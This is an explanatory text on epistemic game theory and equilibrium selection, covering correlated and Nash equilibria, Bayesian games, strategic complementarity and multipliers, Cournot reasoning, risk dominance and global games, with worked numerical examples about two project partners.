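Players' rationalizable beliefs can conflict. Aumann gives an example of a two-player game in which each player has a cautious act that settles the result at 1 for one player and −1 for the other. Without a further assumption, both could take a risk instead, each believing they have a two-thirds chance of winning 9 and a one-third chance of losing 9. Each would then expect to gain 3, even though one player's gain is always the other's loss.

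Aumann excludes such cases by assuming a common prior. This means the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs, as if they had started with the same probabilities and then learned different things. Together with common knowledge of rationality, this assumption leads to what he calls a correlated equilibrium.

For example, in Version A of the project, a friend shuffles six cards. Four say that both Ana and Ben should work, one says that only Ana should, and one says that only Ben should. The friend draws a card and tells each of them privately whether to work.

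- If the friend tells Ana to work, the card is one of five, and Ben works on four of them. Her probability that he works is 0.8, which is below her threshold of 5/6, so she should work.
- If the friend tells her to idle, she knows that Ben is working, so she should idle.

The same holds for Ben, so neither gains by disobeying. Each has an expected payoff of (4 × 5.4 + 3 + 6)/6 = 5.1. Tossing a coin to decide who works alone would give each only 4.5.

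Aumann proved that the friend and the cards are unnecessary, because the players' private information, whatever it is, serves the same purpose. His model has a set of possible states of the world, each of which specifies what every player knows and does. In every state, each player's act maximises her expected payoff given what she knows. In each state where Ana works, working is at least as good as idling given her information, so it is also at least as good on average across those states. The cards satisfied the same condition when the friend told her to work.

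Although a state includes Ana's own choice, Aumann argues that the choice gives her no evidence about what Ben will do beyond the information that led her to make it.

The common prior makes a large difference to version A. Under common belief in rationality alone, Ana and Ben could both be certain to idle. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who idles must believe the other works with probability at least 5/6. So if both idle with probability *d*, the probability that Ana idles while Ben works must be at least 5*d*, and so must the probability that Ben idles while Ana works. The three probabilities total at least 11*d* and cannot exceed 1, so *d* is at most 1/11.

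Aumann defends the common prior assumption by comparing probabilities with tastes. He argues that it makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is, but not what to like. He sees no rational basis for different probabilities among people who have always had the same information. Critics reply that players in a single encounter may never have shared a starting point. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and points out that Aumann's conclusion depends on it. Brandenburger and Dekel show that if the priors may differ, and the players must choose well even after events they had thought impossible, the acts they might choose are exactly the rationalizable ones, with correlated beliefs allowed.

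### What Nash equilibrium adds

In a correlated equilibrium, Ana may not know what Ben believes about her. When the friend tells her to work, she can't tell whether Ben thinks she is 80% or 100% likely to work. In a Nash equilibrium, she would know.

Every act that players use in a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable. Such acts are best responses to one another, so no round of elimination can remove any of them while the others remain. But some rationalizable acts are not used in any equilibrium, and some players may prefer them. In one of Bernheim's games, the only equilibrium gives each player 3. If the players avoid their equilibrium acts and try to outguess each other, with equal chances of success, each gets 3.5 on average.

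Aumann notes that the usual argument for playing an equilibrium can sound circular. Ana plays her part only if she believes Ben will play his, and that belief makes sense only if he believes she will play hers. The circularity is harmless if the beliefs have independent support, and Bernheim's example of such support is a non-binding agreement made before the game. If the players agree on anything other than an equilibrium, at least one of them will have a reason to break the agreement.

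*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) examines what players must know for their choices or beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium, where "know" means "give a probability of 1 to". If each player is rational and knows her own payoffs and the others' actual choices, the choices must form a Nash equilibrium, since each is a best response to the others. In a two-player game, if each player knows both players' payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other believes about her choice, then the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium, even if neither player knows what the other will choose.

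Ben knows Ana's belief and payoffs, and he knows that she is rational, so he can give positive probability only to acts that are best responses to her belief. The same reasoning applies to Ana's belief about Ben.

In version A, this rules out almost every pair of beliefs. Suppose Ana gives Ben a probability of 1/2 of working. If Ben knows this, he is certain that she will work. If Ana knows that he is certain, she must conclude that he will idle, which contradicts her 1/2. Only three pairs of beliefs avoid such a contradiction:

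- Ana is certain that Ben will idle, and Ben is certain that Ana will work.
- Ana is certain that Ben will work, and Ben is certain that Ana will idle.
- Each thinks the other will work with probability 5/6.

With three or more players, the conditions are stronger. The players must still know one another's payoffs and rationality, but they must also have a common prior, and their beliefs must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

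Even if everyone knows everyone's beliefs, those beliefs may not form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies while Matt chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their coins match. In the only Nash equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the 2. But Matt could think that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and still give a match a probability of 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. Aumann and Brandenburger construct such a case in which the players have a common prior, rationality is common knowledge, and everyone knows everyone's beliefs. All agree about each individual player's likely choice, but their beliefs are not an equilibrium.

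These conditions are sufficient for a Nash equilibrium but not necessary, since players can also reach one by accident. They are also demanding, because people rarely know what others believe. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know what a salesman expects of her if she knows his statistics on how customers bargain, but they do not want to make too much of this example. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* reviews such results and finds them unsatisfactory as a justification for Nash equilibrium, partly because of the common prior assumption.

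### Mixed equilibria as beliefs

The third pair of beliefs in version A is a mixed equilibrium. If Ben works with probability 5/6, Ana's expected value is 5 whether she works or idles, and the same is true for Ben if Ana works with probability 5/6. In the traditional interpretation, each player chooses using a random device that comes up "work" five times in six.

This interpretation is awkward because Ben's probability depends on Ana's payoffs and not on his own, as in the volunteer's dilemma with unequal costs. If her cost of working rose from 3 to 4, her threshold would fall from 5/6 to 5/9, so in the new mixed equilibrium Ben would work with probability 5/9, and Ana would still work with probability 5/6. Aumann also finds it hard to believe that serious people base important decisions on a coin toss.

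Aumann and Brandenburger instead treat the probabilities as beliefs. Ben either works or idles, and 5/9 is the probability Ana assigns to his working. Because this is her belief, it is natural for it to depend on her payoffs. An equilibrium in beliefs requires Ana to be unsure what Ben will do, and Ben to know what probability she assigns to his working. It does not require either of them to choose at random, and it does not predict that people in Ben's position will work five times in nine.

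Harsanyi had found another way to avoid the coin in 1973, using private costs like those in the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each player's cost of working is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2.9 and 3.1. In one equilibrium, each player works if their cost is below about 3.06, which happens with probability 0.82. Their choice looks random to the other player, who doesn't know their cost. If the range narrows to between 2.99 and 3.01, the probability rises to 0.83, and it approaches 5/6 as the range shrinks to zero.

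### Games with private information

Harsanyi published his general method for such situations in 1967–68. Each player has a type, which stands for everything she knows privately, such as her costs or her evidence about the others. She starts with probabilities for the others' types, works out what each type would do, and from these derives probabilities for the others' acts.

Suppose that in version A each person's cost of working can be 2, 3 or 7. Costs are independent, each person knows only her own, and both know the probabilities in the table.

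| Cost | Probability | Gain from working if the other idles | Gain from working if the other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −1 | −4.6 |

A person with a cost of 2 works whatever she believes, and a person with a cost of 7 always idles. So Ana, whose cost is 3, knows that Ben works with probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The whole range is below her threshold of 5/6, so she works. Ben would do the same with a cost of 3, so she concludes that he works with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

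Ana could derive nothing about Ben's choice when both were known to have a cost of 3, but now that she is less sure of his payoffs, she can derive an exact probability for it. If both costs happen to be 3, both work and get 5.4 each, although both working could not be an equilibrium if they knew each other's costs.

This depends on the numbers. If a cost of 3 had a probability of 0.4 and a cost of 7 only 0.1, the probability that Ben works could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Ana would then have to know what he does when his cost is 3, and that depends on what he expects of her. Harsanyi deals with this by looking for a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each type's act is a best response to what the other players' types do. He also assumes a common prior over the types.

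In general, a type must include beliefs about other people's beliefs, because Ben's choice may depend on what he thinks Ana thinks his costs are. A complete description of such beliefs has infinitely many levels. Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Strategic Type Spaces*, show that much less information is enough if the game is fixed. They record only which acts remain possible for each type after each round of removal. In the example, round one rules out idling for a person with a cost of 2 and working for a person with a cost of 7, and round two rules out idling for a person with a cost of 3. With two acts, a type can lose at most one. They prove that for any finite game, a finite set of rules generates all the possible sequences of remaining acts.

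Game theorists usually assume that players are rational even when they have private information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, work on Bayesian games conventionally assumes that every player chooses optimally, so no player allows for an opponent who makes mistakes.

### The exchange between Kadane, Larkey and Harsanyi

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey thought that a player can choose well without any of these concepts. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), they applied to games the subjective view of probability, on which a probability is a person's own degree of belief. Like Stalnaker later, they held that a player needs only her own probabilities for what her opponents will do. Expected utility theory doesn't determine those probabilities, and Kadane and Larkey recommended looking to disciplines such as psychology to learn more about them. They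 thought that whether a game has two players or many matters little, but whether the players meet once or repeatedly matters a lot.

Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this throws away important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that game theory can help a player form reasonable expectations even when she doubts that the others are fully rational. Aumann later made a similar complaint. He thought Kadane and Larkey had ignored that a rational player must consider how the others reason about her, and so wrongly concluded that nothing could be said about her beliefs.

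Kadane and Larkey are right about some games, and Harsanyi is right about others. At the apple stalls, Ana would contradict herself if she were sure that Ben was rational and still thought he might charge 7. Kadane and Larkey's rule alone would not reveal this contradiction, but using the information that Ben is rational, as Harsanyi does, removes it. In version A, she can use the same information and still assign any probability to Ben working. Harsanyi could narrow this down only by adding a theory of which equilibrium rational players expect, which assumes more than their rationality.

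The dispute is partly about what game theory is for. *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), a sequel to Kadane and Larkey's paper, argues that researchers often confuse advice about how to play with predictions of how people do play. Roth and Schoumaker (1983) revisited the exchange in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* and added empirical results, which bear more directly on the predictions than on the advice.

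In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) started from the principle that a person's probabilities should not let someone else make a sure profit by betting against her. They extended this principle to a whole group of players and called the result joint coherence.

In the apple stall example, if Ana charges 5 when she could have charged 4, she must expect to earn at least as much at 5. She should therefore accept a bet, valid only if she charges 5, that pays her what she earns at 5 minus what she would have earned at 4. The same reasoning applies to prices of 6 and 7, and to Ben. An outsider who takes the other side of all these bets never loses money, and makes a profit unless both charge 4. For example, if both charge 5, each earns 50 but would have earned 80 by charging 4, so the outsider collects 30 from each. If Ana charges 5 and Ben charges 6, the outsider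 pays her 20 and collects 80 from him.

Nau and McCardle found that joint coherence supports correlated equilibrium under a weaker assumption than Aumann's common prior. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (1992) extends the approach to Harsanyi's games with private information. It reconciles Bayesian equilibrium with subjective probability but weakens the requirement that the players' acts be statistically independent. This partly supports Harsanyi, since beliefs in a group must fit together in some way. However, the players must be willing to bet openly on the game, which shows each of them something about the others' payoffs and beliefs. Ana and Ben had no opportunity to make such bets before they set their prices.

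Isaac Levi returned to the dispute in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, setting out Kadane and Larkey's point that players can maximise expected value, use all their evidence about one another, and still not reach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ana treats Ben's rationality as an empirical question, as Kadane and Larkey recommend, and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that he is rational and will charge 4, and a 0.1 chance that he will charge 7 out of habit. Charging 4 then has an expected value of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 44, compared with 12 for charging 6, so her doubt doesn't change her choice. In version A, doubts about Ben's rationality matter less than the fact that a rational Ben could do either thing. To estimate which he will do, Ana needs evidence about Ben himself, such as whether he worked on their last project.

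## How complementarity amplifies expectations and substitution dampens them

Even when Ana cannot predict exactly what other people will do, she can often tell how a change in her beliefs about them should affect her choice. If she thinks Ben is more likely to work, she has more reason to work in version B of the project, where both attempts must succeed, and less reason in version A, where one success is enough. With more people, or more than two acts to choose from, she needs a more precise definition of "expecting others to do more".

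### Expecting others to do more

Suppose Ana is considering a weekly card game that three other people might attend. If nobody else comes, going leaves her 6 worse off than staying at home. Her gain from going is 1 if one other person comes, 2 if two do and 3 if all three do. On Tuesday she hears that the others are more eager to go than she thought on Monday.

| Others who come | Ana's gain from going | Probability on Monday | Probability on Tuesday |
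|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Her expected gain is −1.4 under Monday's belief and 0.3 under Tuesday's, so the news changes her decision from staying at home to going.

Tuesday's belief has first-order stochastic dominance over Monday's. This means that for every number of people, the chance that at least that many will come is as high on Tuesday as on Monday, or higher. The chance of at least one rises from 0.6 to 0.8, of at least two from 0.3 to 0.5, and of all three from 0.1 to 0.2. Ana's expected gain depends directly on these chances:

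−6 + 7 × P(at least 1) + 1 × P(at least 2) + 1 × P(all 3)

The numbers 7, 1 and 1 are what each additional person adds to her gain from going. If the acts are complements, none of these numbers is negative, so raising any of the chances cannot lower her expected gain.

Ana's expected gain can fall even when the average number of people she expects rises. If she were certain that exactly one person would come, her gain would be 1. If she thought it equally likely that nobody or all three would come, the average would rise to 1.5, but her expected gain would fall to −1.5.

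The rule also fails if the gain does not keep rising. That is why the shopkeeper had less reason to open on Sundays when she expected all the other shops to open than when she expected only a few to.

The same reasoning applies when people choose how much to do. Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni (2007), in *Expectational coordination in a class of economic models*, consider an agent who is sure that others will do at least a certain amount but unsure how much more. Under complementarity, her best response is at least as high as if she were certain they would do only that minimum. Each increase in her own action is worth at least as much at every level she considers possible as it is at the minimum, so it is worth at least as much on average. Under substitution, her best response is no higher than if she were certain of the minimum.

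Private information can strengthen the effect. A firm that receives good news about demand may infer that its rivals have received good news too. The news is itself a reason to expand, and if expansion is complementary, expecting rivals to expand is another. Vives and Van Zandt's *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities* shows that such games have a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and that in both, agents with better news do at least as much as agents with worse news. Vives's *Games of Strategic Complementarities* (2007) adds that both equilibria rise if the agents' beliefs about one another shift upwards.

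### Reasoning inwards from the top and the bottom

Economists call a game supermodular if each player can rank her acts from low to high and the gain from moving up rises or stays the same as the others move up. If an act has several parts, such as a price and an advertising budget, raising one part must not reduce the gain from raising another. Further technical conditions mainly ensure that each player has a highest and a lowest act and that payoffs do not jump. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) found this structure in models of bank runs, arms races, price competition and the adoption of new technology.

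They proved that if players repeatedly rule out dominated acts in such a game, a highest and a lowest combination of acts survive, and both are Nash equilibria. An example shows why. Suppose each member of a group chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 10 and gets

(2 + r a) e − e²/2

where *a* is the average effort of the others. Her best response is

e = 2 + r a

The slope of her best response, *r*, is how much more she should do for each extra unit she expects from the others. Let *r* be 0.5. Even if the others all choose 10, her best response is only 7. Going from 7 to 8 would change her payoff by 0.5*a* − 5.5, which is −0.5 when *a* is 10 and lower when *a* is smaller. So 7 is better than 8 whatever the others do, and the same argument rules out every other effort above 7. If the others all choose 0, her best response is 2, which is better than any lower effort whatever they do.

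If everyone knows this, everyone can expect efforts between 2 and 7 and repeat the argument with the smaller range.

| Rounds completed | Lowest surviving effort | Highest surviving effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4.375 |

The highest effort after each round is the best response to the highest effort before it. These efforts fall until they settle at a level that is a best response to itself, because otherwise another round would lower them again. When everyone chooses that level, nobody can gain by changing, so it is a Nash equilibrium. The lowest efforts rise to an equilibrium in the same way. Here both sequences approach 4.

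Every rationalizable act lies between the two equilibria, as does every act played in a correlated equilibrium. So if the game has only one Nash equilibrium, common belief in rationality is enough for the players to reach it, even without a common prior or any knowledge of one another's beliefs. Milgrom and Roberts also showed that players who learn from experience eventually stay within the same bounds, under a wide range of assumptions about how they learn.

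These arguments only compare a player's payoffs with the others' acts held fixed, so only the ranking of those payoffs matters. Milgrom and Roberts could therefore apply the result to games that become supermodular only after every payoff is replaced by its logarithm, including several common models of price competition. The rule about beliefs does not carry over to these games, because taking logarithms can change which act has the highest expected value.

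### When the bounds say little

Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that the highest and lowest equilibria can be so far apart that the result rules out nothing. In version B of the project, the lowest combination is both people idling and the highest is both working. Both combinations are equilibria, so Ana can't rule out either act. The same is true of the arms race in which a government wanted to arm only if its rival was likely to.

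Yildiz's (2010) *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games* gives an example in which an employer chooses how much capital *K* to provide, a worker chooses how much labour *L* to provide, and they share the output equally. Suppose the output is 16 times the fourth root of *KL*, and each unit of capital or labour costs its provider 1. In one equilibrium both provide nothing and get 0, and in another both provide 4 and get 12. Every contribution between 0 and 4 also survives repeated elimination of dominated choices. For example, the employer might provide 2 because he expects the worker to provide 0.5, which would be her best response if she expected him to provide about 0.008.

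The upper bound of 4 requires some limit on what each player can provide. Without one, the employer could provide 8 because he expected 32 from the worker, who might provide that much if she expected 2,048 from him, and so on. With a limit, however large, the players can start from it and reason down to 4.

The bounds are tighter in other applications. In an arms race model by Milgrom and Roberts, countries choose how many weapons to hold, the benefit depends on a country's lead over its rival, and building weapons faster becomes increasingly expensive. The highest and lowest surviving plans are the same in this model. The game has a complementary structure if a higher plan means a larger stock of weapons in each period, but not if it means more new weapons in each period.

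### The multiplier

In an equilibrium where everyone makes the same effort, *e* = 2 + *re*, so

e = 2/(1 − r)

With *r* = 0.5, this is 4. Now suppose a bonus makes effort more rewarding and raises everyone's best response by 1, to 3 + 0.5*a*. The new equilibrium is 3/0.5 = 6, so one more unit of incentive has added 2 units of effort. Each person does 1 more because of the bonus, 0.5 more because the others do 1 more, 0.25 more because they do another 0.5, and so on:

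1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

With *r* = −0.5, efforts are substitutes. The equilibrium is 2/1.5 = 4/3, and the bonus raises it to 3/1.5 = 2, an increase of only 2/3. Each person still does 1 more because of the bonus, but then does 0.5 less because the others are doing more, and the later adjustments alternate in sign:

1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − … = 2/3

An employer who tested the bonus on one worker in a large group would see that worker's effort rise by about 1 in both cases, because one worker hardly changes the average. That is half the effect of giving everyone the bonus if efforts are complements with this slope, and one and a half times the effect if they are substitutes.

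The factor 1/(1 − *r*) is Cooper and John's multiplier, which they derived for an incentive that reaches only one agent. Suppose Ana and Ben are the whole group and only Ana gets the bonus, which would raise her effort by 1 if Ben's stayed the same. With *r* = 0.5, her effort rises by 4/3 and Ben's by 2/3, for a total of 2. With *r* = −0.5, her effort also rises by 4/3, but Ben's falls by 2/3, for a total of 2/3. Ana responds by more than the direct effect in both cases, because Ben does more in the first and less in the second, but the total exceeds the direct effect only if their efforts are complements.

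Expectations have similar effects without any bonus. If everyone comes to expect one more unit of effort from the others, each does half a unit more when *r* is 0.5, which partly confirms the expectation, and half a unit less when *r* is −0.5, which contradicts it.

A change can spread through prices in the same way. Suppose two coffee sellers each sell 12 − 2*p* + *p′* bags, where *p* is the seller's own price and *p′* is the other's, and neither has any costs. Each seller's most profitable price is 3 + *p′*/4, so both charge 4. If one seller's cost then rises to 1 a bag, her price rises to about 4.53 and her competitor's to about 4.13, even though the competitor's costs have not changed.

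### When there are several equilibria

The multiplier grows as *r* approaches 1. With *r* = 0.9, one unit of incentive for everyone adds 10 units of effort, if the range of efforts is wide enough. If *r* is below 1 everywhere, the group can have only one equilibrium in which everyone makes the same effort. If there were two, each person's best response would have to rise by as much as the others' effort from one to the other, but it rises by less.

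Cooper and John therefore note that complementarity is necessary for several equilibria of this kind but not sufficient. The slope of the best response must be at least 1 somewhere, and if it exceeds 1 at an equilibrium, there must be others. In a weakest-link group, where only the lowest effort counts, the best response is to match the others up to some limit. The slope is then exactly 1, and every effort level up to that limit is an equilibrium.

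Vives and Yildiz use the example of people searching for trading partners, where searching is more worthwhile if others search too. Suppose a trader's best effort is 2 if the others' average effort is 3 or less, and 8 if that average is 7 or more. Between 3 and 7, the best effort rises by 1.5 for each unit increase in the average. There are three equilibria, at 2, 5 and 8. The one at 5 is unstable, because if everyone expects an average slightly above 5, each trader's best effort is higher still, and repeated adjustments take them to 8. If they expect an average slightly below 5, they end up at 2.

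If trading becomes more valuable and raises every best response by 0.5, the lowest equilibrium rises to 2.5 and the highest to 8.5. Milgrom and Roberts proved that in supermodular games, a stronger incentive for everyone never lowers the lowest or highest equilibrium. But the middle equilibrium falls from 5 to 4, which Yildiz uses to warn against assuming that every equilibrium moves in the expected direction. Traders who had been at 5 would still search more, because they would now want to do 5.5, then 6.25, and would eventually reach 8.5. If a group has several stable equilibria, the slope doesn't determine which one its members should expect.

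### Two firms and three firms

Reasoning works differently under substitution, as a model of competition that Cournot published in 1838 shows. Firms choose how much to produce without seeing one another's choices, and the total *Q* determines the price, *P* = 1 − *Q*. Assume they have no costs. If the other firms produce *R* in total, a firm that produces *q* earns

q (1 − q − R)

which is highest at

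q = (1 − R)/2

If the firm is unsure of *R*, it can use the expected value of *R*, because its profit falls at a constant rate as *R* rises.

With two firms, neither should produce more than 1/2, its best output if the other produces nothing. Knowing this, each should produce at least (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4. Since the other will produce at least 1/4, each should produce at most (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8, and therefore at least 5/16. Each step halves the distance to 1/3, so 1/3 is the only output left. Two firms that know each other's payoffs can reach this result by reasoning alone, and each earns 1/9.

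With three firms, the first step again rules out any output above 1/2. But the other two firms could still produce 1 between them, which would bring the price down to zero. A firm's best output therefore ranges from 0, if the others produce that much, to 1/2, if they produce nothing. Every output in that range is a best response to some total, so further steps rule out nothing more. The game still has only one Nash equilibrium, in which each firm produces 1/4.

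Bernheim, who derived this result for three or more firms, notes that extreme outputs depend on extreme and perhaps improbable beliefs. A firm would produce nothing only if it were certain that both its competitors would produce 1/2, each believing that the other two would produce nothing. But moderate beliefs also allow a range of outputs. A firm that expects a total of 0.4 from the others should produce 0.3, and one that expects 0.6 should produce 0.2.

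The difference comes from the slope, which is how much a firm's best output changes for each unit of change in the others' average output. The slope is −1/2 with one competitor and −1 with two. When it is between −1 and 0, each step shrinks the range of possible outputs. At −1, any error in the firm's expectation of the others' average produces an equally large error in its own output.

Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni found the general pattern in economies with so many agents that no single one affects the total. Under substitution, the highest and lowest surviving totals are best responses to each other, as 0 and 1/2 are for the three firms, but they need not be equilibria. A game can therefore have a unique equilibrium that its players cannot reach by reasoning, which never happens in a supermodular game.

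One of their examples is a large number of farmers who plant before they know the price. Suppose the price is 12 minus the average crop, no farmer can grow more than 12, and each grows half the price he expects. The only equilibrium is a crop of 4. An average crop between 0 and 12 means a price between 0 and 12, so crops must be between 0 and 6. Prices must then be at least 6, so crops must be at least 3, and repeating this reasoning narrows the range to 4. If each farmer instead wants to grow twice the price he expects, the only equilibrium is 8, but the same reasoning rules out no crop from 0 to 12, because a farmer who expects a large enough glut plants nothing and one who expects a large enough shortage plants as much as he can.

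### Reversing one player's acts

Two Cournot firms can reason their way to equilibrium because measuring the second firm's output in reverse makes their game supermodular. The highest combination then pairs the first firm's largest output with the second firm's smallest. By Milgrom and Roberts's result, the highest and lowest surviving combinations are both equilibria. The game has only one equilibrium, so only one combination survives.

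With three firms, reversing one firm's acts leaves the other two as substitutes for each other. Further reversals do not help, because reversing a second firm's acts makes the two reversed firms substitutes again, and reversing all three leaves every pair as it was.

Even with two players, the reversal does not guarantee a precise prediction. In version A of the project, it makes "Ana works and Ben idles" the highest combination and "Ana idles and Ben works" the lowest. Both are equilibria, so the bounds again do not rule out any combination.

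The reversal does show that the two players disagree about which equilibrium is better. Milgrom and Roberts discuss two oil companies with neighbouring tracts of land. Each can drill now or wait to see what the other finds. The more likely one company is to drill early, the more the other gains by waiting. Each company's best equilibrium is therefore the one in which its neighbour is most likely to drill early, which is the neighbour's worst equilibrium.

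### Tests outside the laboratory

Researchers cannot establish complementarity just by observing that people act alike. Firms may raise their prices together because each is responding to the others, or because the cost of a shared material has gone up. Vives and Vravosinos survey several studies that try to separate the two explanations, including one by Amiti and colleagues on Belgian manufacturers' prices.

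Chen and colleagues (2010) studied investors who withdraw money from mutual funds. A fund may have to sell assets to pay the investors who leave, and those who stay can bear part of the cost, so withdrawals by others can be a reason to withdraw too. Withdrawals cost more in funds whose assets are hard to sell, and the study used this difference between funds to identify complementarity among investors. Hertzberg and colleagues (2011) used an expansion of Argentina's credit registry, which records information about borrowers, as a natural experiment. Such a change lets researchers make a comparison that doesn't rely only on everyone's behaviour moving together.

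Vives and Vravosinos warn that complementarity has little predictive power without further assumptions. Even when the acts have a natural order, as prices do, the direction of the response doesn't predict its size. A response slope of 0.2 gives a multiplier of 1.25, and a slope of 0.8 gives a multiplier of 5. A slope above 1 at an equilibrium means that other equilibria exist. Evidence only that people respond positively to one another is not enough to determine which of these cases applies.

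## Choosing whether to rely on others in a coordination problem

In version B of the project, where both attempts must succeed, both working and both idling are Nash equilibria. Each person's expected value is 0.6 if both work and 0 if both idle. Ana should work only if she thinks Ben is more than 5/6 likely to work, but she can't tell from this threshold which equilibrium to expect.

In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten discussed two ways of choosing between equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it, so both working payoff-dominates both idling. Risk dominance depends on what a player loses by being the only one to depart from an equilibrium, which Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, call the deviation loss. Ana loses 3 by working if Ben idles, and 0.6 by idling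 if he works. When both players have the same two acts and payoffs, the equilibrium with the larger deviation loss risk-dominates, so here both idling risk-dominates both working. The act in the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either act, as idling was for Ana at *p* = 1/2.

If the players' payoffs differ, risk dominance compares the products of their losses from deviating alone. Suppose the effort of working reduces Ben's payoff by only 0.5, so he loses 0.5 by working alone and 3.1 by idling while Ana works. Ana's corresponding losses are still 3 and 0.6. The product is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for both idling and 0.6 × 3.1 = 1.86 for both working, so working now risk-dominates. Ben will work if he thinks Ana is more than 14% likely to, which gives her more reason to count on him. In general, both working risk-dominates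 if the two players' belief thresholds add up to less than 1. Here they are about 0.83 for Ana and 0.14 for Ben.

The case for working is that Ana and Ben have no conflict of interest. Both prefer the same equilibrium, and each knows that the other does. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority for this reason, though Harsanyi favoured risk dominance in a 1995 paper. Ben's preference for both working gives him a reason to work only if he is confident that Ana will, and the same is true of Ana. Payoff dominance also ignores how much each would lose by being wrong about the other. If both working brought 0.01 each instead of 0.6, it would still select working, although Ana would need to be more than 99.6% sure that Ben would work.

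Risk dominance accounts for that loss, but it assumes even odds, which are hard to justify if Ana has evidence about Ben. If he worked on all ten of the similar projects they have shared, she may reasonably put the probability that he will work on this one above 5/6.

### When a promise carries information

Ben could promise to work, but Aumann pointed out that such a promise may carry no information, even when both players would like him to keep it. This happens if Ben would want Ana to work even when he plans to idle.

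Suppose anyone who works also brings lunch for the other. Even if Ben plans to idle, he wants Ana to work, so he will promise to work whether or not he intends to, and she learns nothing from the promise. Now suppose there is no lunch and Ana's working slightly disturbs Ben. He wants her to work only if he is going to work too, so he has no reason to make a false promise and she can believe him. Such side effects don't change anyone's best response when Ana and Ben can't talk, but when they can, the side effects determine whether Ben has a reason to mislead her.

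*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) describes the same contrast in an investment problem. The contrast also applies to the arms race. A government is better off if its rival is unarmed, even if the government itself arms, so it would promise to stay unarmed whether or not it meant to keep the promise. In such cases, seeing the other side act first is better evidence of its intentions than a promise.

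### An investment game with noisy signals

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that if players are even slightly unsure of the payoffs, only one equilibrium may remain. They called such games global games. Morris and Shin explain the reasoning with one of Carlsson and van Damme's examples. If Ana and Ben both invest, each gets *t*. A lone investor gets *t* − 1, and anyone who does not invest gets 0.

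Ana's belief threshold is 1 − *t*. If *t* is above 1, investing dominates, and if *t* is below 0, not investing dominates. If both players know that *t* lies between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does. The equilibrium in which both invest is payoff-dominant throughout this range, but it is risk-dominant only if *t* is above 1/2.

Now suppose neither Ana nor Ben knows *t*. Each sees a private signal equal to *t* plus an error. The two errors are independent, with a bell-shaped distribution around zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Before the signals arrive, every value of *t* is equally likely, so Ana's best estimate of *t* is her own signal, and Ben's signal is as likely to be above hers as below it.

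With a signal below 0, Ana should not invest even if she is sure that Ben will, and the same is true for him. If her signal is 0.1, she should invest only if Ben is at least 90% likely to. But he won't invest if his signal is below 0, which has a 24% chance given hers, so he is at most 76% likely to invest and she should stay out. This argument rules out investing at every signal up to about 0.15. Ben can reason the same way, so Ana can repeat the argument with 0.15 in place of 0. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, since a person whose signal is above 1 invests whatever the other does.

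| Rounds completed | Does not invest if signal is below | Invests if signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The two limits approach 1/2. A person whose signal is exactly 1/2 thinks the other person is as likely to have a higher signal and invest as to have a lower signal and stay out. The expected value of investing is then 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Each person therefore invests only if their signal is above 1/2, which matches the risk-dominant choice.

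Smaller errors do not change the cutoff. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.01 and both signals are 0.4. Ana and Ben are each practically certain that *t* and the other's signal are close to 0.4. Neither invests, although each would gain about 0.4 if both did. Each knows that the other's signal may be a little lower, that a person with that lower signal would worry about a signal lower still, and so on down to signals at which nobody would invest.

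### Uncertainty about project B

Ana and Ben can't reason this way about project B, because they know all the payoffs and neither act dominates. Suppose instead that the project's value, which was fixed at 10, can vary, and they see only noisy signals of it. Idling dominates if the value is below 8.3, because they wouldn't cover their costs even if both worked. But no value makes working dominant, because a lone worker can't succeed and always loses 3.

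They can therefore reason upwards from low values but not downwards from high ones. If the noise is small, they can rule out working at signals below about 16.7, the value at which working becomes worthwhile if the other is equally likely to work or idle, so both idle when the project is worth about 10. They can't rule out idling at higher signals, so it is still an equilibrium for both to idle at every signal.

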